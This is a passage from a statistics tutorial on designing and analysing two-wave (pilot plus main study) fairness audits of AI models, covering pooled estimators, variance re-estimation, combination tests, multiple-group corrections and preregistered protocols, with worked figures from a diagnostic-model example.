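As the ranges become narrower, the estimate approaches the main-study result. If the main study's size can change with every small change in the pilot disparity, the pilot data add almost nothing to the estimate. The formula also assumes normal data with a known variance and a main study whose size depends on the disparity. An audit that adapts to variances would need a different formula.

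Fixed weights can be unbiased after every pilot in one special case. In the earlier group of 200 people, the model was right for 80% overall, but for 90% of the 50 people in the pilot and 76.7% of the rest. If the auditor gives the pilot a weight of 50/200, its share of the entire group, the pooled estimate averages

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.767 = 0.80

The same cancellation occurs whatever the pilot results are. To estimate a disparity with this method, the auditor sets a separate weight for each group. The estimate stays unbiased because the proof for fixed weights applies to each group separately.

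### The case for merging data in large samples

Li and Owen (2024), in *Double machine learning and design in batch adaptive experiments*, recommend the opposite of the tutorial's advice: "pooling data, not estimators". They prove that in large samples this is at least as precise as the best possible weighted average of the estimates from each batch. Their setting is an experiment with a treatment and a control, where researchers know some characteristics of each participant and the chance of receiving the treatment may differ between batches.

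The reason is easiest to see without the characteristics, when their method amounts to merging each arm's pilot and main data. Averaging the pilot and main disparities gives the pilot the same weight for both groups, even though it may supply a sixth of one group's data and a tenth of the other's. Merging weights the pilot by its share of each group's data. If both waves divide their samples between the groups in the same proportions, the two methods are equally precise. The more those proportions differ, the greater the advantage of merging.

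This advantage is usually small in an audit. In the diagnostic example, the best average of the two waves has less than 1% more variance than merging. Even if one group's standard deviation were three times the other's and half of all the data came from an equally split pilot, the difference would be about 4%. To recover that difference, an auditor can use a different fixed weight for each group, based on the sample sizes they expect before running the pilot.

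Li and Owen also criticise another researcher's proposal to discard the first batch. They call it inadmissible, meaning that another method is always at least as good and sometimes better. This holds in their setting because the first batch stays a fixed share of the total as the study grows. The criticism matters less for an audit whose pilot is 2% of the data.

Their proof is consistent with the earlier results on bias. They take the batch sizes as given, so the researcher cannot stop early because of a striking result, and they require the treatment probabilities to approach fixed values as the study grows. The weights also approach fixed values, and any remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error. To keep the adaptation from distorting the estimate, they divide the participants in every batch into several parts. Assignments in each part may depend only on earlier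 results from the same part, so the researcher can fit each part's prediction models using data from the others.

An auditor should be cautious about borrowing the full method. In a randomised experiment, adjusting for characteristics such as age makes the estimate more precise without changing which effect is estimated. A fairness audit compares groups that may really differ in age, so the same adjustment would estimate the disparity between people of similar ages. That estimate may be useful, but it measures a different disparity from the one defined at the start of the audit.

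### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main options for the diagnostic audit, with a pilot of 200 and a main study of 1,400.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study alone | None after any pilot | 0.0425 | New people from both groups |
| Fixed-weight pooling | None on average over all pilots | 0.0400 | A preset weight and a main study that always takes place |
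| Naive pooling | Tiny if only variances matter, possibly large otherwise | 0.0398 | Confidence that the disparity did not influence the design |
| Probability weighting | None on average over all pilots | 0.0400 with exact group sizes | A fixed total and known, positive probabilities |
| Conditionally unbiased estimator | None within each preset range | Depends on the ranges | Normal data with known variance, and a formula suited to the design |
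| Li and Owen's pooling, without characteristics | Negligible in large samples | About 0.0398 | Large batches with stable allocations |

Fixed-weight pooling seems the best default for an audit with a pilot of this size. It captures nearly all the precision available and does not rely on the auditor's memory of what influenced the design. A much smaller pilot, making up say 5% of the data, lowers the standard error by only about 2.5%, so an auditor might prefer the simpler option of reporting the main study alone.

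### When the two waves measure different things

All these methods for combining the waves assume that both waves estimate the same disparity. If the disparity was U_P during the pilot and U_M during the main study, fixed-weight pooling estimates wU_P + (1 − w)U_M, which may not equal the model's disparity at any time. Suppose the developer updates the diagnostic model between the waves and the disparity falls from 20 points to 10. With a pilot weight of 0.125, the pooled estimate will average 11.25 points. The auditor should drop the pilot from the estimate, or run the new version of the model on the pilot cases if their inputs and labels are still available.

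Fixed weights protect against changes that affect both groups equally. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* warns that if success rates are rising while an experiment shifts people towards one treatment, that treatment will look better than it is. The same can happen in an audit. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in both groups between the waves, perhaps because cases became harder. The auditor samples 100 people from each group in the pilot, then 100 from group 1 and 700 from group 2. The merged accuracies average 85% and 81.25%, a disparity of 3.75 points where none exists. Each wave taken separately shows no disparity on average, and neither does any average of the two that uses the same fixed weights for both groups. An auditor who expects conditions to drift should therefore not choose separate weights for each group.

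A change in the labelling rule creates the same problem as a change in the model. If labellers stop counting borderline cases as positive after the pilot, the two waves measure different true positive rates. The auditor has to relabel the pilot cases anyway to estimate the variances, and can use the same labels in the pooled estimate.

Changing the metric after the pilot can bias the pooled estimate, even though the auditor can usually calculate the new metric from the pilot's records. If the auditor switched from accuracy to the false positive rate because the pilot showed a larger disparity there, the pilot probably exaggerates that disparity. Pooling with preset weights doesn't remove this bias, and only the main study gives an unbiased estimate.

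The two waves may also cover different populations, for example if the pilot runs at one hospital and the main study at five. If the hospitals differ mainly in their patients' ages, the auditor can reweight the pilot to match the age mix in the main study. This works only if the model performs equally well on patients of the same age and group at every hospital. Li and Owen allow for some changes of this kind between batches, but an auditor with 20 positives from group B in the pilot has little chance of checking the assumption.

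The auditor also cannot rely on comparing the two disparities to find out whether something changed. In the diagnostic audit, the pilot and main-study estimates differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is 12.5 points. The estimates would have to differ by about 24 points for a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a change. The auditor should instead record the model version, labelling instructions and recruitment sites for each wave, and use those records to decide whether the pilot belongs in the estimate.

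## Testing and reporting the result of a two-wave audit

The pooled disparity estimate in the diagnostic audit is 0.096, and fixed weights make it unbiased. The auditor also needs a standard error to test this estimate or put a confidence interval around it. A standard error calculated from the merged data can be too small because the pilot influenced how much data the auditor collected.

### How resizing makes the variance look too small

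Medical statisticians call a pilot internal if its data stay in the final analysis and external if researchers use it only for planning. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in three-arm trials with 'gold standard' design* (2016) traces the internal pilot to a 1945 paper by Stein, and its use in clinical trials to Wittes and Brittain in 1990. A pilot complicates the test only if the auditor reuses its data. With an external pilot, the main study is an ordinary random sample once its size is set.

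Suppose an auditor compares average match scores, runs a pilot with 20 people, and sets the total sample size in proportion to the estimated variance. The true variance is 1, so the right total is 40. A variance estimate from 20 people is typically off by about 30%, so this example uses two pilots, one with an estimate 30% too low and one with an estimate 30% too high.

| Variance in the pilot | Total sampled | Pilot's weight | Average final variance estimate |
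|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 1.3 | 52 | 0.38 | 1.12 |

The two final estimates average 0.95, which is 5% too low. As in naive pooling, this happens because the pilot gets more weight after a low estimate than after a high one.

For normal data, the shortfall is about 2/N, where N is the total sample size the auditor would need if they knew the variance. It raises the Type I error rate of a one-sided 5% test to about 5.4% when N = 40 and to 5.01% when N = 1,600. The shortfall is larger when the variance depends on rare mistakes. For a model with 90% accuracy, it is about 7/N, or 1.4% in a group of 500.

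Published figures are similarly small. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* covers trials in which researchers re-estimate both the outcome variance and the disease prevalence, a problem close to the diagnostic audit. The highest Type I error rate it reports is 5.64%, and testing at 4.38% instead of 5% controls the rate. Large trials often need no correction.

Resizing in response to the disparity is much more harmful. It can more than double the error rate, according to *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for drug regulators. For example, an auditor might test a pilot of 50 people per group, stop if the result is significant, and otherwise add 450 per group and test the merged data. If each test uses the usual 1.645 cutoff, a model with no disparity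 has about a 9% chance of failing one of them.

### Resizing without looking at the groups

Researchers can often avoid the problem by calculating one variance from everybody in the pilot without using the group labels. Clinical trial statisticians call this blinded re-estimation.

*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for paired yes/no outcomes. Its example is a glaucoma trial, but the same test suits an audit that submits each CV to a hiring model twice, under two different names. Only the pairs in which the model's answers differ are informative. If the model treats the names equally, each of those pairs has a 50% chance of favouring either name. This remains true whatever size the auditor chooses for the second wave, as long as the choice is based on the number of differing pairs and the auditor hasn't checked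 which name the model preferred.

In their simulations, which aimed for 80% power, this method achieved power between 83.0% and 85.5% with first waves of 15 to 60 pairs. Starting with 60 pairs required 79 in total on average, compared with 96 when starting with 15, because the smaller wave's poor estimate of how frequently answers differ often made the second wave larger than necessary.

The gap between unpaired groups slightly inflates a blinded variance. Maeda, Hattori and Friede (2026), in *Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation Accounting for Uncertainty in Mid-trial Estimation*, treat this as a useful safety margin, but one that may not be enough when the pilot is small. They cite trials that recalculated their sample size from 12 and 22 people. They propose planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance. An older remedy replaces the normal cutoffs in the sample-size formula with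 those of the t-distribution. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, this older remedy adds about 17% to the total sample size after a pilot of 12 people and 9% after a pilot of 20.

Extreme scores can inflate the variance estimated from a small pilot, making the planned sample larger. In a clinical example in *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (2026), the standard blinded and unblinded variance estimates from 5 or 10 patients per group led to much larger trials than an estimator designed to resist outliers. The difference was smaller with 50 patients per group. This problem affects audits of continuous scores, but not audits that count right and wrong answers.

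Blinding has two limits in a fairness audit. It cannot guide the split between groups, because the Neyman formula needs a separate standard deviation for each. It also loses its guarantee when the tolerated disparity is not zero. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, the labels carry no information about who it gets right, so the blinded data reveal nothing about the gap. But at a tolerated disparity of 5 points the groups differ, and the mixed variance then carries some information about the gap. ICH similarly warns that, even after blinded resizing, ordinary tests can have too high an error rate in non-inferiority trials, which test whether one treatment is worse than another by more than a set margin.

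Most two-wave audits will therefore use the group labels, and need an analysis that allows for it.

### Calculating the variance wave by wave

The simplest solution is to estimate the variance separately in each wave. Whatever the pilot finds, the main study is an ordinary sample of known size, so chance variation in the pilot cannot distort a variance calculated from the main data alone. For the true positive rate, each group contributes to the variance its rate times one minus the rate, divided by its number of positives.

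| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | 0.14 | 0.0897 |
| Variance from group A | 0.84 × 0.16 / 50 = 0.0027 | 0.79 × 0.21 / 252 = 0.0007 |
| Variance from group B | 0.70 × 0.30 / 20 = 0.0105 | 0.70 × 0.30 / 180 = 0.0012 |
| Standard error of the disparity | 0.1148 | 0.0427 |

The auditor then combines the two variances using the squares of the weights fixed in the protocol, 0.125 and 0.875:

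standard error = √(0.125² × 0.1148² + 0.875² × 0.0427²) = 0.040

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.096 gives a 95% interval of about 0.018 to 0.175.

If the auditor tolerates no disparity, the estimate is 2.4 standard errors above zero. This exceeds the one-sided cutoff of 1.645, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the model finds cases in group B at least as often as in group A. The size of the disparity is much less certain. At the low end of the interval, the model misses about 2 more cases per 100 in B than in A, and at the high end it misses more than 17.

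With a tolerated disparity of 0.05, the estimate is only 1.15 standard errors above the limit. If the true disparity were exactly 0.05, about one audit in eight would produce an estimate at least this high, so the auditor cannot say that the model breaks the limit. The auditor also cannot say that the model meets it, because most of the interval lies above 0.05. Even if the true disparity is 0.10, a study with this standard error has only a 35% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.05. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 6,300 people at the best split.

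The auditor can test the disparity against both zero and 0.05 without correcting for multiple tests. A disparity significantly above 0.05 is also significantly above zero, so the second test adds no false positives when the model has no disparity.

The squared-weight standard error is reliable when the size and split of the main study depend only on variances. It can be unreliable if they also depend on the pilot disparity, even though the pooled estimate is unbiased. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy in both groups. The auditor pilots 50 people per group, adds 450 per group if the pilot disparity is above 10 points and 50 otherwise, and gives each wave a weight of one half. By direct calculation, the nominal 5% test then has a Type I error of about 7%. This happens because pilots that exaggerate the disparity lead to large main studies, which shrink the standard error when the estimate is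 too high.

### Combining the z-statistics

A combination test fixes this by giving preset weights to the two test statistics instead of the two disparities. The auditor calculates a z-statistic in each wave, which is the distance from the tolerated level in that wave's own standard errors:

z_P = (0.14 − 0)/0.1148 = 1.22

z_M = (0.0897 − 0)/0.0427 = 2.10

The protocol sets two weights whose squares add up to one. With the pilot expected to supply an eighth of the people, these are √0.125 = 0.354 and √0.875 = 0.935, and the combined statistic is

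z = 0.354 × 1.22 + 0.935 × 2.10 = 2.40

The auditor compares this with 1.645 as usual. For a tolerated disparity of 0.05, the same steps give 1.15, so both conclusions stand.

If the true disparity equals the tolerated level, z_M has a standard normal distribution in large samples, whatever happened in the pilot. It is therefore independent of z_P. A weighted sum of two independent standard normal values is also standard normal if the squared weights add up to one. The auditor may therefore choose the size of the main study for any reason, including the pilot disparity, as long as the study takes place. ICH recommends tests with preset weights because they stay valid even if researchers depart from their planned rule.

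The auditor can get a matching interval by finding every disparity the test would not reject. In the diagnostic audit, this interval is almost identical to the one above. Its midpoint is the compromise by Lawrence and Hung described in the previous section, so an auditor who resized the study heavily might report the fixed-weight estimate alongside the interval.

The test loses power when the main study is much larger or smaller than planned. If the auditor planned two waves of 50 per group but the second grew to 450 per group, weighting the waves equally would reduce power as much as discarding a fifth of the data. The test also fails if the model misses no positives in the pilot, because the pilot's standard error is then zero and z_P is undefined. The auditor can avoid this by specifying in the protocol an exact test for each wave, such as Fisher's when the tolerated disparity is zero,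 and converting its p-value to a z-statistic.

### Batched least squares

Zhang, Janson and Murphy developed a similar test in *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020), which studies algorithms that shift people towards whichever treatment seems to work better. When two treatments are equally good, chance decides which one gets most of the people, and the split stays random however large the experiment is. The paper proves that the ordinary merged estimate then need not be normally distributed, so the usual cutoffs can be wrong even in a huge sample.

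The method fits a separate least-squares regression in each batch. With two groups and no other variables, the regression gives the difference between the group averages. The researcher divides each difference by its standard error, adds the results, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of batches. For the diagnostic audit, this gives (1.22 + 2.10)/√2 = 2.35.

This is a combination test with equal weights, which suits batches of similar size but not a small pilot followed by a large main study. If the true disparity is 0.10, equal weights would reduce the power of the diagnostic audit from 80% to about 73%, so the weights of 0.354 and 0.935 are better.

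The original version also assumes that outcomes vary equally in every arm, which is rarely safe in an audit. Kemper and Rostam-Afschar have since implemented a version whose intervals allow for unequal variances. Like fixed-weight pooling, all these methods guard against changes over time that affect both groups equally. ICH considers such time trends perhaps the most worrying problem for trials that keep changing how they allocate patients. It suggests changing the allocation only once or a few times and combining the stages with preset weights, as a two-wave audit already does.

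### Audits with several groups

Suppose an auditor compares each of four groups with the same reference group and runs each test at the 5% level. If the model treats all five groups equally, the chance of at least one false positive is a little lower than the roughly 19% for four independent tests, because the comparisons share a reference group.

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the four comparisons at 5%/4 = 1.25%, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. It raises the one-sided cutoff from 1.645 to 2.24, so the audit needs 54% more people than without the correction to keep 80% power for each comparison. Testing all ten pairs would raise that increase to 89%. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. The auditor tests the smallest of the four p-values at 5%/4, then the next at 5%/3, and so on, stopping at the first that is not significant. In a two-wave audit, these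 p-values should come from the combined z-statistics.

If an auditor uses the pilot to drop some groups, the safest analysis uses only the main data and corrects for the remaining comparisons. To include the pilot data, the auditor should correct for all the original comparisons, because the pilot results influenced which ones continued. Robertson and colleagues warn that adapting to one outcome can bias estimates of any outcome correlated with it, so an audit that stops early because of a gap in accuracy may also misstate the gap in false positive rates.

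Some audits summarise all the groups in one number, such as the variance of the groups' accuracies or the gap between the best and worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that such summaries overstate the true differences, because sampling error makes the groups look different even when they are not. For the variance across groups, the excess has a simple form:

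average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

If true accuracy is 85% in each of five groups of 100 people, the true variance across groups is zero. The measured variance still averages 0.001275, because each group's squared standard error is 0.1275/100 = 0.001275. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the measured gap between the best and worst groups averages about 8 points. If one group has only 10 people, the apparent standard deviation rises to 6 points.

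Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance between groups. The result can be negative, which means the groups varied less than sampling error alone would produce on average. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, need a further correction because each resample contains the original sampling error plus a second layer from the resampling. Lum and colleagues correct for both. When they applied this to the Adult census data, a common test dataset for fairness research, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were. This shows how easily small groups can make a model look unfair, though it does not prove that the model was fair.

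The same bias arises with two groups if the auditor reports the size of the gap without its direction. If there is no true disparity and the standard error is 4 points, the absolute gap averages about 3 points. The auditor should report the signed difference, even when the headline is only about the size of the gap.

### What to fix before the pilot

All these methods depend on decisions the auditor made before seeing the pilot data, so the auditor should write those decisions down and deposit a dated copy publicly or with a third party. ICH's draft is a useful model. Under it, researchers should record why they need to adapt, what may change and by what rule, how they will analyse the data, who will see the early results, and how the design performs in calculations or simulations.

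The ICH E20 guideline covers confirmatory clinical trials, not fairness audits, and was still a draft in mid-2026. The International Council for Harmonisation endorsed it for consultation in June 2025. *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* shows that the European Medicines Agency passed the responses, which included requests for more examples, to the drafting group. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), the council's Assembly did not list E20 among the guidelines adopted as final in June 2026 and scheduled its next meeting for November.

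The table adapts these ideas to an audit, using figures from the diagnostic example where they help.

| Decision | What the protocol should fix |
|---|---|
| Metric | The true positive rate, the model version and the labelling rule |
| Groups | Definitions, the comparisons to test and the correction for testing several |
| Disparities | Tolerated levels of 0 and 0.05, and 0.10 as the smallest disparity the audit must be able to detect |
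| Pilot | 100 people per group, a minimum number of positives, and what to do if the pilot falls short |
| Split | The allocation formula, the smallest share for each group, and a default if the pilot gives no usable variance |
| Total | 1,400 people in the main study, or a formula with a minimum and maximum |
| Analysis | A pilot weight of 0.125, z-statistic weights of 0.354 and 0.935, and a one-sided 5% test |
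| Stopping | The conditions for cancelling the main study, none of which may depend on the disparity |

If the pilot sets the total sample size, the auditor has to decide whether that total can be lower than originally planned as well as higher. In Wittes and Brittain's restricted design, the total never falls below the original. Birkett and Day's unrestricted design lets it fall as far as the size of the pilot, as *Blinded sample size re-calculation in multiple composite population designs with normal data* (2020) explains. The restricted design is safer for most audits, because a pilot with unusually few errors can make a much smaller study look adequate. The unrestricted design makes more sense if labels are very expensive and the original total was a cautious guess.

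The protocol should also specify who can see the pilot disparity. ICH points out that anyone who knows the resizing formula and the new sample size can work out the early result. A developer who did this during an audit could change the model before the main study. Allowing only two or three sample sizes makes this calculation much less informative. The auditor can also keep the exact formula in a sealed part of the protocol and publish it at the end.

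ICH expects researchers to report the early results, the changes they made, any departure from the plan, and any notable difference between the stages. In the diagnostic audit, the auditor should therefore publish the pilot's 42 out of 50 and 14 out of 20 separately from the main study's 199 out of 252 and 126 out of 180. The auditor should also explain why the main study sampled 500 people from A and 900 from B, and say whether the model or the labelling rule changed between waves.

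### How a reader can spot a faulty analysis

A reader who has the counts from each wave can redo the calculation in a few minutes. If the report gives only 241 out of 302 for group A and 140 out of 200 for group B, the auditor has probably merged the raw data from the two waves. This mistake hardly changes the result of this audit. It would matter more if the auditor had chosen the sample size after seeing the disparity, and the reader cannot check this from merged counts.

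To detect a disparity of 0.14, the diagnostic audit would need about 800 people at the best split. If a report justifies a main study of that size by "expecting" a disparity of 0.14, and the pilot estimate was also 0.14, the auditor probably took the target from the pilot. A pilot weight that exactly matches the final sample sizes is also suspicious if the total was not fixed in advance.

Unreported pilots are harder to find. One clue is an unexplained uneven split between groups, since the auditor must have had estimates of the standard deviations to choose it. Other clues are case numbers that start at 201, or a labelling rule that the auditor "refined in early testing". An unreported pilot does not bias a main study that the auditor analysed without the pilot data and would have published anyway. The reader should ask whether other models or groups also had pilots, and what happened to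 those pilots.

A reader can also compare the test with the dated protocol to check that its direction was chosen in advance. An auditor who picks the direction of a one-sided 5% test after seeing which group did worse has a 10% chance of a false alarm, because a large enough gap in either direction would have counted. If there is no protocol, the reader can calculate a two-sided interval from the main-study counts alone. For the diagnostic audit, this interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.173. It lies above zero, so the evidence points to a disparity against group B even without the pilot.
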